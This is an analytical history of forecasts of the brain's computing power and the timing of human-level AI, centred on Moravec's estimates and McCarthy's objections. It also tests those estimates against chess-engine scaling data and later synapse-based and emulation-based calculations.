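Over the 25 years the price fell by a factor of 200,000, or tenfold every 4.7 years, so his five-year rule is a fair summary. Whole computers got cheaper more slowly. The chart shows a small computer at $100,000 in 1962 and another at $1,000 in 1974, a tenfold drop every six years, although the later machine was also better.

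His forecast departed from the rule for the first five years. He argued that prices fall faster when a product reaches a mass market, as happened with transistor radios, and that cheap processors were about to go into washing machines, televisions and cars. He wrote that the price could fall a hundredfold in five years during such periods. The marked prices never fell quite that fast. Their steepest long fall was 125-fold in eight years, from 1957 to 1965.

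Moravec based his starting price on the LSI-11, a small 16-bit computer from the makers of the PDP-10. It cost under $500 in large quantities, and another $500 would buy more memory. He judged the result "somewhat less powerful than the KA-10". A million of these machines would cost a billion dollars in 1976, but he expected prices to fall a thousandfold by 1986, bringing the cost of the same power down to a million dollars. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) remembered planning an effort on the scale of the Apollo moon program that would last about ten years and cost a few billion dollars. He may have been remembering the cost at mid-1970s prices, when a million processors and their connections would have cost roughly that much.

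The million dollars did not include the network Moravec designed to connect the processors. Any processor could use it to send a message to any other in a few microseconds, and he expected it to cost about as much as the processors themselves.

In the May essay, Moravec forecast that a million dollars would put human equivalence "within reach" in about ten years. In the popular version, he also supposed that software would keep pace, partly because big computers greatly help programmers. Machines that think as well as people would then begin to appear in ten years, and fifteen years later they would cost as little as a pocket calculator.

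### McCarthy's comments

McCarthy replied in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a computer file dated May 29. He began by claiming that current ideas in AI might fail to produce human-level intelligence or vision even with a billion times the present processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec was asking for. He also claimed that present computers, if programmed well enough, could achieve human-level intelligence and "perhaps" human-level vision.

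McCarthy then conceded that the shortest path to AI might well include the millionfold increase. All three of his opinions are consistent, because a program that would run on a PDP-10 may be much harder to find than an inefficient one that needs a million times the computing power.

McCarthy conceded nothing on brute force, calling Moravec's claim "simply false". He used Moravec's own figures to argue against it. If the visual system applies a thousand operators to each image and a PDP-10 needs 160 seconds for each operator, the machine can process one image in 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. The newer KL10 would take 32,000 seconds, just under nine hours. Moravec had already used several times 160,000 seconds of computer time, so McCarthy argued that if he really knew a brute-force solution to vision, he could demonstrate it on a single picture over a weekend. McCarthy also thought that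 a computer could skip far more of the work than Moravec's factor of 16 allowed, which would make the demonstration even quicker.

This is a good argument against the claim that solutions were already known, because even a computer too slow to let a robot see in real time can show that a method works. It is a weaker argument against needing more computing power, because Moravec did not know which thousand operators to apply and would have had to find them by trial and error. At 44 hours a picture, a test on ten pictures would have taken more than two weeks on a machine that the whole laboratory shared. Even on the KL10 it would have taken nearly four days, and he would have had to repeat it after every change.

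McCarthy also objected to reasoning from animals. He argued that evolution can reach only some of the designs open to an engineer, so a machine doesn't have to think with networks of neurons just because animals do. He acknowledged that he might have misunderstood Moravec on this point. Moravec in fact agreed that there must be far smaller and more efficient ways to build something equivalent to a person.

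Moravec seems to have accepted some of McCarthy's smaller criticisms in the popular version. In May he had written that modern man was "probably" not the most individually intelligent animal. McCarthy replied that modern man probably was, and Moravec later changed "probably" to "perhaps". He kept the sentence about known brute-force solutions word for word.

### McCarthy's later views

McCarthy's opinion of the old machines became firmer over time. In 2007 he wrote that the computers of thirty years earlier, the generation he and Moravec had argued about, were fast enough, and he left out the "perhaps" about vision. Its inclusion in 1976 may have reflected a distinction he had drawn in a 1973 memo, *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence*, where he called vision a major scientific problem, mainly separable from the main problem of AI.

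McCarthy never offered a date of his own because, he wrote in the memo, nobody understood intelligence well enough to plan a program of development that would probably produce it in a specific time. He repeated this for the rest of his career. In McCarthy and Sawyer's *Ray Kurzweil* (2002), two separate letters about the futurist, he objected to putting any date on human-level AI. It might take five years or 500, he wrote, though he doubted it would take 500. He also grouped Kurzweil with Moravec as a "cheer leader". In lecture slides from 2004, McCarthy said that neither the next factor of 1,000 in computer speed nor bigger neural networks would be enough, and that AI most likely needed fundamental new ideas.

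McCarthy did not dispute Moravec's hardware forecasts. At the end of 1986, the year the ten-year date arrived, he was reviewing the manuscript of Moravec's book *Mind Children* for Harvard University Press. In his notes, *Review of Moravec's Mind Children* (1986), he called the extrapolations of computer power "rather dull, though not inaccurate". He recommended publication and asked Moravec to be franker about his wishful thinking.

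By 2007 McCarthy was using games to make his case. Chess programs played at grandmaster level, but they made up for poor understanding by doing thousands of times as much computation as a person, or many millions of times as much for IBM's Deep Blue. He expected that better understanding would produce human-level programs that computed far less. Go programs were still very bad, a "scandalous weakness" that he blamed on their inability to divide a position into parts and analyze each one separately. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players. Its designers had trained neural networks on a great many games, using far more computing power than any laboratory had in 1976, and had not taught it to divide up positions. McCarthy was right that new ideas were necessary, but the ideas behind AlphaGo would have been of little use on a PDP-10.

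### What each man had to assume

Moravec's date depends on five assumptions:

1. The brain's useful computing power is about a million times that of a PDP-10.
2. A program written by people can match the brain on roughly that much hardware.
3. The price of computing falls a thousandfold by 1986, from about $1,000 for a small PDP-10.
4. Somebody spends the money and connects the machines.
5. Programmers find the software by the time the hardware is ready.

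McCarthy could have rejected the date by doubting any one of them, and he doubted the fifth most. His own claim about existing computers also requires that a program for human-level intelligence can fit in about a megabyte of memory and run acceptably at about a million instructions a second. That would mean either that the brain works very wastefully or that most of what it does has little to do with intelligence. His main evidence was his conviction that heavy computation is a sign of poor understanding.

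Moravec attacked that conviction in 1998, in an exchange that the economist Robin Hanson opened with some objections to a later article of Moravec's (*Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, Hanson 1998). Moravec replied that McCarthy and others had made a "giant mistake" in thinking they could achieve full intelligence by skimming off the conscious surface of thought. He argued that most human cleverness is unconscious and requires both enormous computing power and enormous amounts of accumulated knowledge. When Hanson pressed him, he accepted that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received a gigantic computer, but he still thought that computing power was setting the pace.

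Moravec and McCarthy agreed on more than the tone of their exchange suggests. Both believed machines could think and that better programs would need less hardware. Neither thought speed alone would produce intelligence, and Moravec wanted more computing power so that people could experiment with it. They differed over whether a researcher in 1976 would get further by looking for an efficient theory or by acquiring a much bigger computer, though McCarthy's remark about the shortest path left even that question partly open.

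### What the missed date refutes

Moravec's price forecast was wrong by a factor of at least 10,000. It implied that the power of a PDP-10 would cost about a dollar in 1986, but by his own account in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, it still cost tens of thousands of dollars in the mid-1980s. He had expected a thousandfold improvement in ten years, whereas Nordhaus's rate for 1975–85, 24 percent a year, compounds to less than ninefold. That difference accounts for a factor of about 100, and the rest must come from his starting price. He had priced processors and memory in bulk, without the rest of a working computer, and had probably overrated the LSI-11. His later figure of $100,000 for 1 MIPS in the early 1980s is a hundred times what he thought he could pay in 1976.

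Nobody had the hardware in 1986, so the absence of machine intelligence that year is not evidence against the brain estimate or in favor of McCarthy. It is a reason not to predict a date from a short-term boom in one component. By the end of the 1970s, Moravec had given up on an Apollo-sized project and was thinking of a timescale of about twenty years.

A computer built in 2004 provides a fairer test of Moravec's 1976 forecast. According to Moravec, Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers that year for about $6 million and measured their speed at over 10 trillion operations a second. Each million dollars therefore bought about 1.7 trillion operations a second, equivalent to 1.7 million PDP-10s at 1 MIPS each. The hardware he had specified was available at his price about eighteen years late, or somewhat less after adjusting for inflation. Human-level AI still did not exist, either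 because software had not kept pace, as McCarthy would have expected, or because Moravec had underestimated the computing power required. Moravec chose the second explanation and had by then raised his estimate a hundredfold. He also pointed out that robotics researchers could not get time on such machines.

Judging by modern language models, both explanations seem partly right. A million PDP-10s would carry out about 10^12 instructions a second. If each instruction counted as a FLOP and memory were no obstacle, they could run a model with 100 billion active parameters at five tokens a second, roughly the pace of a person talking. Training a frontier model, at 10^26 FLOP, would take them about three million years. Moravec's number was a reasonable guess at the computing power needed to run a capable program, but he expected people to write that program, and the method that eventually worked,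 training, needed far more computation to produce it.

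## Thirty years of AI research at one million instructions per second

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec argued that decades of cheaper computers had done so little for AI because AI programs had not been run on more powerful machines. By his account, general computer power grew a hundred-thousandfold from 1960 to 1990, but a typical AI program had about 1 MIPS throughout, so AI research "marked time" for thirty of its first fifty years. If he was right, the failures of those years are weak evidence of what AI can do on faster machines, because hardly anyone had tried using them for AI.

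### From the IBM 704 to the personal computer

In the 1950s the few AI centers had the largest computers available, often an IBM 704. The first reasoning and translation programs disappointed their sponsors, but after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the American government kept paying for medium-sized machines in case AI suddenly succeeded. Military funding fell at the end of the Vietnam War, and laboratories made do with aging PDP-10s for most of the 1970s. In the 1980s many groups bought the VAX, a minicomputer, and then workstations such as the Sun-3, which gave each researcher their own computer. The table combines the speeds and round prices from the article with those for each period in Moravec's *Power and Presence* (1998).

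| Period | Typical machine | Price | MIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | IBM 704 | Similar to a 1998 supercomputer | A good fraction of 1 |
| 1960s | PDP-1, PDP-6 | A few million dollars | A good fraction of 1 |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | $1 million | Just under 1 |
| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 | $10,000 | 1 |
| 1990 | Low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 |

After 1990 the power available to each program roughly doubled every year, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998.

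With a 1-MIPS computer, Moravec's own robot, the Stanford Cart, stopped to compute for about 10 minutes per meter of travel and lost its way about every 20 meters, according to *Slow, risky 3D navigation (1 MIPS)*, a page on his website. Ten minutes at 1 MIPS is 600 million instructions, which a 500-MIPS computer would finish in just over a second.

### More machines instead of faster ones

Moravec's explanation is that the price of a researcher's computer fell about as fast as computing per dollar rose, so its speed changed little. In the 1980s, a laboratory could buy a hundred Sun-3s for what one PDP-10 had cost in the 1970s. The number of AI researchers had grown, and falling prices gave more of them a machine, but individual programs didn't run much faster.

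His figures don't quite fit together. If computing per dollar rose 100,000-fold while the price of a machine fell from a few million dollars to a few thousand, the machine of 1990 should have been about a hundred times as fast as the machine of 1960. The early computers were probably slower than he assumed. Even the PDP-10 of 1967 ran at only 0.38 MIPS, and the machines of 1960 were presumably slower still. Speeds therefore more likely rose slowly than stayed flat, increasing perhaps tenfold in thirty years. Researchers also gained from no longer sharing machines, since a personal Sun-3 gave its owner about ten times a typical PDP-10 user's share of computing power, even when both machines ran at 1 MIPS.

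In his 1998 exchange with Hanson, Moravec said AI had no supercomputers mainly because it lacked money, and to a lesser extent because McCarthy and others had taught generations of students that they did not need them. Hanson asked whether it would have been better to fire most of the researchers and give the rest supercomputers. Moravec replied that giving all the equipment to one percent of the sites would have made each a hundred times as powerful, putting them about seven years ahead, but that the political fallout might have cut funding by 90 percent. Hanson answered that the remaining sites would still have had ten times as much each.

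Moravec answered with a simple model. A thousand researchers with $100,000 workstations wait 20 years for computers powerful enough for human-level AI, while ten researchers with $10 million supercomputers wait 14 years. He doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in that time. The model also suggests that spreading the money across more researchers delayed progress less than it seems, because workstations soon catch up with supercomputers. At the slower doubling rate of the 1960s and 1970s, though, a hundredfold lead would have lasted about 13 years.

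### Checking the plateau

Moravec's figure of hundred-thousandfold growth in general computing power agrees well with Nordhaus's price record. Nordhaus's growth rates from 1960 to 1990 compound to about 110,000-fold. This check is not fully independent, because one of Nordhaus's formulas for early computers came from Moravec.

The plateau is harder to confirm. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, estimated the training compute of 19 milestone learning systems from 1952 to 2010 and found that it doubled about every 21 months. That growth, a factor of about 120,000 over thirty years, doesn't necessarily contradict Moravec, because training compute also grows when a program runs for longer. On their trend, a milestone system took somewhat under a million FLOP to train in 1960 and about 80 billion in 1990. A computer doing a million operations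 a second would finish the first in less than a second and the second in about a day.

Researchers could thus have followed the whole trend on 1-MIPS machines by letting them run longer. This weakens Moravec's conclusion more than it weakens his claim about speeds. Running a slow machine for longer could give a researcher far more computation for training a small network, but it would not help a robot that had to react to what it saw. The sample is also small, with only nineteen systems, all of them milestones rather than typical programs.

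Some AI researchers had faster hardware. Moravec (1998), in *The big freeze*, lists chess, oil exploration and intelligence gathering as exceptions. Hanson asked about the Connection Machine, a computer built from thousands of small processors. Several of these machines went to AI laboratories. Moravec spent part of 1992 trying to run a robot-mapping program on one with 4,096 processors. He never got more than about 40 MIPS from it because the processors spent too long exchanging data. Two of the workstations on his desk would have done as well.

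By then the plateau was ending. In 1992 a group at Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated Sphinx II, which used a 15-MIPS workstation and 100 MIPS of signal-processing circuits to recognize continuous speech from any English speaker. Moravec (1998) reports in *Carnegie Mellon's self-driving Navlabs* that the computing power of the university's Navlab vehicles rose from 1 MIPS in 1986 to 100 in 1996. These successes support his view that computing power had been holding AI back. But Sphinx II also learned from hundreds of hours of recorded speech, so its designers needed data and a learning method as well as speed.

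Hanson also objected that Moravec's evidence came from fields, such as chess and speech recognition, that many AI researchers had avoided because they thought computer speed limited progress in those fields. These researchers worked instead on problems they thought depended on how much a program knew. Progress in chess on faster machines would therefore not show that faster machines would have helped these researchers' work.

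### Chess on the fastest machines

Chess is a good test of hardware because programmers knew early on how to use a faster computer to play better. In 1949 Shannon outlined a program that looks ahead through the possible moves, scores the resulting positions, and picks the best move, assuming the opponent will do the same. A faster computer can look further ahead in the same time, though each extra move of lookahead multiplies the number of positions.

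By Moravec's account, the first full chess program, which Alex Bernstein wrote for the IBM 704 in the late 1950s, played very badly. Computer companies later lent chess programmers their best machines for the publicity. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, traces the turn toward raw speed to the program Chess 4.5 in the late 1970s. In the early 1980s, Belle, a machine Bell Laboratories built only for chess, became the first to reach national master level. Cray Blitz, running on a Cray supercomputer, and the special-purpose Hitech led the field in the mid-1980s, followed by a series of machines using Hsu's chips.

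The first of these chess machines, ChipTest, examined 50,000 positions a second, according to *So IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov*, a 1997 *BYTE* article. The last, Deep Blue, averaged 200 million when it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. A leading program for personal computers examined 15,000 to 20,000 positions a second.

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, tracked chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that the programs' computing power grew 38 percent a year. At that rate, it would have risen about 16,000-fold during the thirty years of Moravec's plateau. They measured strength by Elo rating, a scale on which a player 200 points ahead of an opponent can expect to score about three points out of four. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 points, and differences in computing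 power accounted for 88 percent of the variation in strength. That percentage probably overstates hardware's contribution. Computers and programs improved over the same years, so comparing strength with computing power alone attributes some of the programmers' work to the machines.

### What Deep Blue's speed was worth

Moravec rated Deep Blue by asking how fast an ordinary computer would have to be to play the same way. Chess programs on such computers used about 16,000 instructions per position, so:

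200 million positions per second × 16,000 instructions = 3.2 trillion instructions per second

Hans Moravec put Deep Blue's speed at about 3 million MIPS, 6,000 times his figure for a typical AI program of 1998, and cited it in support of his estimate of the brain's computing power. Hsu put the work at up to 40,000 instructions per position, which makes up to 8 million MIPS at 200 million positions per second. Both figures apply only to chess, because most of the speed came from 480 chess chips. The general-purpose part of the machine had only about 1,000 MIPS.

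Even Deep Blue depended heavily on software. Its search used alpha-beta pruning, a method that McCarthy was among the first to propose in the 1950s. Once the program finds a reply that shows a move is bad, it stops examining the other replies to that move. Deep Blue searched close to 40 billion positions per move, and Hsu calculated that without pruning it might have needed to search up to 40 billion times as many, a factor far larger than any improvement in chips.

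Fast programs had also lost to strong players who found their weaknesses. Cray Blitz lost 4–0 to David Levy in 1984, although the two were of similar strength, and Kasparov won his first match against Deep Blue in 1996. For the rematch, Hsu's team put more chess knowledge into the chips rather than doing software work that could have made the system two to four times as fast.

### A modern program at the speed of old computers

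If chess strength came mostly from hardware, a modern program should play badly at the speed of an old computer. *Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, tested this with Stockfish 8, one of the strongest chess programs that didn't use a neural network. In 10,000 matches on a modern computer, Stockfish played slowed-down copies of itself and several older programs. Hippke slowed Stockfish by limiting the number of positions it could search, then used old speed tests to work out which computers could have searched that many under tournament conditions.

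Stockfish reached Kasparov's rating of about 2,850 at 68 MIPS. A good desktop computer of 1994, with a 100-megahertz Intel 486 processor, ran at about 70 MIPS. By this estimate, the right program could have matched Kasparov on a desktop PC three years before Deep Blue beat him. Hippke concluded that replacing older programs with modern software was equivalent to multiplying computing power by 100 to 1,000.

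The AI researcher Paul Christiano then offered prizes for a more careful version in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021). He asked for published data, tighter control of memory, and a test of old programs on new machines. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (Hippke, 2021) replaced the MIPS ratings with measurements of how many positions Stockfish examined per second on old processors. With these measurements, Stockfish would reach Kasparov's level on hardware from 1997. PC programs of the time reached that level only around 2006, so the estimated software lead shrank from about 15 years to about 10.

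However, the table in the revised post suggests an earlier date than 1997. It shows that a rating of 2,850 requires searching roughly 80,000 positions per move. A Pentium PC of 1995, at 6,200 positions a second, would take 13 seconds, and a 386 PC of 1989, at 1,000 a second, would take 80 seconds. Both times are within the limit of about three minutes per move in the Kasparov match. Hippke's correction may therefore have gone too far, although he warned that his speeds for older machines could be off by a factor of a few.

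There are other reasons to treat any exact year with caution. Stockfish's rating comes from games against other programs, while Kasparov's comes from games against people, so the two ratings may not be comparable. In a comment on the original post, Hippke said that the test had used a gigabyte of memory, which was almost unheard of on a 486, but he later reported that memory size made only a few points' difference to Stockfish. Actual matches support the broader finding. According to Fandom's *Deep Blue*, the program Deep Fritz beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik in 2006 while running on a PC and examining only 8 million positions a second, a twenty-fifth of Deep Blue's speed.

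### How much came from software

Hippke (2021), in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, tested old software on new hardware by playing Rebel 6, a program from the 1990s, against Stockfish. Stockfish won all 1,000 games, so he could not measure the gap. He then compared the Stockfish versions of 2013 and 2021. The older one needed 32 times as much computing power to match the newer one, while a good desktop processor had become about eight times as fast. By his estimate, hardware accounted for 30 to 50 percent of the gain in strength over those eight years and software for the rest. He tested only fast games, and the newer version included a small neural network. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as those from hardware.

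The split depends on the period, because extra speed helps a slow program much more than a fast one. In Hippke's revised table, doubling the search from about 4,300 to 8,500 positions per move adds 335 points, but the last doubling, to 17.5 million, adds only 14. Hardware should therefore have mattered most when computers were slowest, as Moravec argued.

The same table gives a rough estimate of how well a 1-MIPS computer could have played chess. At Moravec's 16,000 instructions per position, it would examine about 11,000 positions in three minutes, enough for a rating of around 2,300. This is master strength, about the level Belle needed special circuits to reach. In 1967 the program Mac Hack, running on a PDP-6, drew one game and lost four in its first tournament. If a modern program could be squeezed into a PDP-10's memory, it would play far better on 1970s machines than the programs of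 the time did. This supports McCarthy, although the modern program would still be much weaker than Kasparov on those machines.

McCarthy's argument is weaker on how anyone would have found such a program. Stockfish's developers test each change by playing thousands of fast games, and Hippke noted that long games would take too much time. At 1 MIPS, a single game played slowly enough for master strength would last several hours, so testing each change this way would have taken years. Much of the improvement in chess software came from the kind of experimenting that Moravec had wanted computing power for in 1976.

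## Moravec's 1998 estimate of the brain's computing power

By 1998 Moravec had raised his estimate of the brain's computing power to 100 million MIPS, a hundred times the power of the million PDP-10s he had wanted in 1976. He based the new estimate on the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, rather than treating every neuron in the brain as a switch, as he had before. Anatomists understood the retina well, and roboticists had written programs that did some of the same work, so he could work out how many instructions the retina's job took and scale that number up to the size of the whole brain.

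A human retina contains about 100 million neurons. It sends its results to the brain along a million nerve fibers, each of which signals whether the light in one small patch of the image differs from place to place (an edge) or from one moment to the next (motion). Moravec counted this as a million detections per image, at ten images a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so:

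1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS

He took the brain, at 1,500 cubic centimeters, to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina:

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second

The same calculation appears in *Brains, Eyes and Computers* (Moravec, 1998), a chapter of his book *Robot*. It works out to 1,000 instructions a second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. Moravec conceded that this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 precisely timed pulses a second. His estimate of 10^14 instructions a second for the whole brain therefore assumes that programmers will find efficient code to do the job of a thousand neurons together without imitating each one.

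### The retina's 1,000 MIPS

This part of the estimate had hardly changed in 22 years. The figures in Moravec's 1976 essay imply that applying one simple operator to a million pixels ten times a second would have required 1,600 PDP-10s, or about 1,600 MIPS.

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, checked Moravec's steps for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), consulting more than thirty experts. One of them, Barak Pearlmutter, expected Moravec's figures for robot vision to be accurate. The rate of ten images a second is easier to dispute. People stop seeing separate frames at about that speed, but Moravec acknowledged in 1988 that they can still see flicker at up to 50 flashes a second. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle used 100 repetitions a second in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human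 Brain* and got ten times Moravec's figure for the retina.

Besides detecting edges and motion, the retina also anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when an expected flash does not come, and adjusts to light levels that vary a billionfold over a day. Researchers have trained neural networks to predict the pulses that retinal cells send in response to natural scenes. Carlsmith estimated that two of these networks need roughly 10 million and 100 million FLOP/s per nerve fiber, whereas Moravec had allowed 1,000 instructions per second. At those rates, one retina would need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, and the higher figure equals Moravec's estimate for the entire brain.

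Carlsmith had good reasons to give these results little weight. A network that predicts individual pulses solves a harder problem than a robot needs to solve, and its designers had no reason to make it small. He also pointed to EfficientNet-B2, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories and must do something like edge detection in the process. Running it on ten images a second takes about 10^10 FLOP/s, only ten times Moravec's estimate for the retina, although its images are smaller than the eye's. Moravec's 1,000 MIPS was probably too low, but by a factor closer to 10 or 100 than to 10,000.

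### From the retina to the brain

The multiplication by 100,000 is less reliable. Moravec described the retina as less than a centimeter square and half a millimeter thick. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar, whom Carlsmith cites, gives an area of 25 square centimeters and a thickness of 0.16 millimeters, for a volume of 0.4 cubic centimeters. By these figures, the brain is less than 4,000 times as large as the retina, and Moravec's method gives about 4 × 10^12 instructions a second instead of 10^14. Even if the true area is half Sarpeshkar's figure, the estimate is below 10^13.

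Volume may also be the wrong thing to scale by. The table applies Carlsmith's ranges for the alternatives to Moravec's 1,000 MIPS.

| Basis for scaling | Brain as a multiple of the retina | Operations per second for the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10^12 to 10^13 |
| Energy use | 4,000 | 4 × 10^12 |
| Mass or volume | 4,000 to 100,000 | 4 × 10^12 to 10^14 |
| Synapses | 100,000 to 1,000,000 | 10^14 to 10^15 |

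Moravec scaled his estimate by volume rather than neuron count because the retina's neurons are unusually small and close together. He reasoned that if evolution could have filled the brain with smaller neurons just as easily but did not, a given volume of large neurons is probably as useful as the same volume of small ones. Anders Sandberg, who studies brain emulation, replied in 1998 that the retina and the brain have different structures and face different constraints, and that neuron count was the better guide.

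The cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement, shows how much this choice matters. It has about 80 percent of the brain's neurons but only a tenth of the brain's volume. Scaling by neuron count would imply that it does most of the brain's computing, yet a few people born without a cerebellum have only mild intellectual impairment. Volume has the opposite weakness, since much of the brain consists of long fibers that carry signals between regions. Synapses, the junctions where one neuron influences the next, are arguably the best of the four measures because signals combine there. Scaling by synapses brings the estimate back to 10^14 or more, although Moravec reached that figure by a different method.

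All of these multipliers assume that the rest of the brain works roughly as the retina does. Moravec stated this assumption openly in a later essay, *Ripples and Puddles*, writing that most of the brain remains mysterious but its neurons seem to work about as hard as those in the visual system. He thought the retina might do more computing for its size than average, because vision matters so much to survival. Nick Bostrom similarly argued in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) that evolution had probably optimized edge detection more thoroughly than higher thought.

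The strongest objection to the estimate is that it may leave out most of the computation needed for learning, because it is based on the retina, which changes much less with experience than the cortex does. Moravec partly allowed for this by separating training from use. He expected big computers at a factory, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own, to do the learning and copy the results into each robot.

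Moravec also used chess to support his figure. Deep Blue's 3 million MIPS were a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to the game. Nobody has measured that fraction. Kasparov would have been using about a third of his brainpower if the brain's total were 10 million MIPS, and about a three-hundredth if it were 1 billion, and neither fraction is obviously absurd. The comparison also assumes that playing chess at Kasparov's level requires as much computing as Deep Blue used. In Hippke's first test, Stockfish reached Kasparov's rating at 68 MIPS, which by the same reasoning would mean Kasparov was using less than a millionth of his brainpower.

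### How the target and the date moved

Moravec's target rose twice. The table combines his 1976 forecast with his account in *Robot Predictions Evolution*.

| When he made the forecast | Operations per second | Computer he had in mind | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 10^12 | $1 million | About 1986 |
| End of the 1970s | 10^12 | A supercomputer | About 2000 |
| Mid-1980s | 10^13 | $10,000 | 2020 or 2030 |
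| 1998 | 10^14 | $1,000 | 2020s |

Moravec's higher estimate of the brain's computing power accounts for only part of the delay. In 1976 he needed a million operations a second per dollar, and by 1998 he needed 100 billion. The higher brain estimate contributed a factor of 100 to that hundred-thousandfold increase, and the lower price he assumed for the machine contributed a factor of 1,000. He no longer expected anyone to pay for a very expensive machine. In 1998 he asked why anyone would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person when millions of real people were available. He concluded that humanlike machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000.

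By December 1997, according to Bostrom, the fastest supercomputer ran at 1.5 × 10^12 operations a second, which was more than Moravec's 1970s target. Moravec had raised the target to 10^13 more than a decade before, when no computer came close to either figure, so that increase does not look like an excuse made after hardware caught up. An earlier essay of his, in the archive of the Ars Electronica festival, equates the new target with the computing power of ten thousand Cray 2 supercomputers. The rise to 10^14 is harder to defend, because it came from scaling up from the retina to the brain by volume instead of neuron count, and using the retina size Sarpeshkar gives would have left the estimate below 10^13.

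Moravec's recollections in 2004 differ from the 1976 text in more than the budget. He remembered getting 10^12 by comparing switching in the brain with switching in computer circuits. In 1976 he had compared the brain's switching with a PDP-10's instructions, and the figure of 10^12 is a million PDP-10s at 1 MIPS each. He also dated his use of the retina to the mid-1980s, although his 1976 calculation for vision already started from the optic nerve.

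The 2004 account also attributes the figure of 10^13 to neuron count. But Moravec's 1998 article gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of 1,000, which would lead to 10^12. Getting 10^13 takes a multiplier of 10,000. That is midway, in orders of magnitude, between 1,000 and the 100,000 he later used for volume, so he may have compromised between the two.

### Counting signals at synapses

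Most other estimates multiply the number of synapses by the signals each one receives per second and by the operations needed to imitate the effect of a signal. In 1989, Merkle used this as one of three methods. Bostrom used it for what he called an upper bound, and Kurzweil's 1999 estimate has the same form. Carlsmith gave a range for each quantity.

| Estimate | Synapses | Signals per second at each | Operations per signal | Result |
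|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle | 10^15 | 10 | 1 | 10^16 |
| Bostrom | 5 × 10^14 | 100 | 5 | 10^17 |
| Kurzweil | 10^14 | 200 | 1 | 2 × 10^16 |
| Carlsmith | 10^14 to 10^15 | 0.1 to 1 | 1 to 100 | 10^13 to 10^17 |

Bostrom's figures actually multiply to 2.5 × 10^17. His factor of five is the number of bits in each signal, which measures information rather than computation, so it doesn't really belong in the product.

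The estimates differ most in how often neurons fire. If each synapse in Bostrom's estimate carried one signal a second instead of 100, and each signal counted as one operation, the total would be only 5 × 10^14 operations a second, five times Moravec's figure.

Merkle's energy calculation helps to decide which rate is realistic. In many nerve fibers, an impulse jumps between gaps in the fiber's fatty insulation, which are about a millimeter apart. Merkle calculated from the electrical charge involved that each jump uses 5 × 10^-15 joules. The brain consumes about 25 watts, and he guessed that 10 of these were available for useful computation, which is enough for at most 2 × 10^15 jumps a second. He then estimated how many jumps each synaptic signal takes. A person recognizes a picture in a tenth of a second, and in that time a signal travels about 100 millimeters and can pass at most 100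 synapses. That is one synapse per millimeter, or about one jump per synapse, so the brain could handle about 2 × 10^15 synaptic signals a second.

At the same energy per signal, Bostrom's 5 × 10^16 signals a second would take 250 watts, ten times what the whole brain uses. This favors the much lower rates that Carlsmith used, but it doesn't rule out Bostrom's rate, because Merkle's distance between synapses is a rough guess. Merkle settled on a range of 10^13 to 10^16 operations a second, and his own retina calculation gave 10^12 to 10^14.

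Bostrom also used his comparison to predict when the best supercomputers would match the brain: between 2004 and 2008 if that took 10^14, and between about 2015 and 2024 if it took 10^17. He was right about the hardware, as IBM's Roadrunner passed 10^15 in May 2008 and Japan's Fugaku ran at about 4 × 10^17 by 2020. Bostrom expected the leading AI laboratories to have such power within another ten years, and thought neuroscience might have supplied the software by then. The software that succeeded came from training neural networks on data, with little help from detailed maps of the brain.

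### How much of the brain's detail matters

Counting synapses assumes that a program can ignore what happens inside a neuron. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom estimated how much computing power it would take to include those processes. They listed levels of detail at which someone might build a whole brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces a brain's internal workings as well as its behavior.

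| What the model represents | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10^15 |
| Individual neurons that fire pulses | 10^18 |
| Electrical activity along each neuron's branches | 10^22 |
| Proteins in each part of a neuron | 10^26 |
| Single molecules | 10^43 |

The required computing power rises so fast because a finer model has more parts and must update them more often. A model of neurons firing pulses updates 10^15 connections 1,000 times a second, which makes 10^18 updates a second. A model of electrical activity divides the neurons into 10^15 compartments and recalculates each one 10,000 times a second. Each recalculation takes 1,000 operations, so the total is 10^22 operations a second. Moravec's 10^14 is below all these levels, which is consistent with his aim of a machine that could do what people do, whether or not it worked the same way inside.

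Carlsmith had the same aim and examined several ways of estimating how much computing power would be enough. His main range, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, comes from the synapse calculation. The upper end also allows for learning and for fairly detailed models of what makes a neuron fire. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough, given the right software, and put the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed at less than 10 percent.

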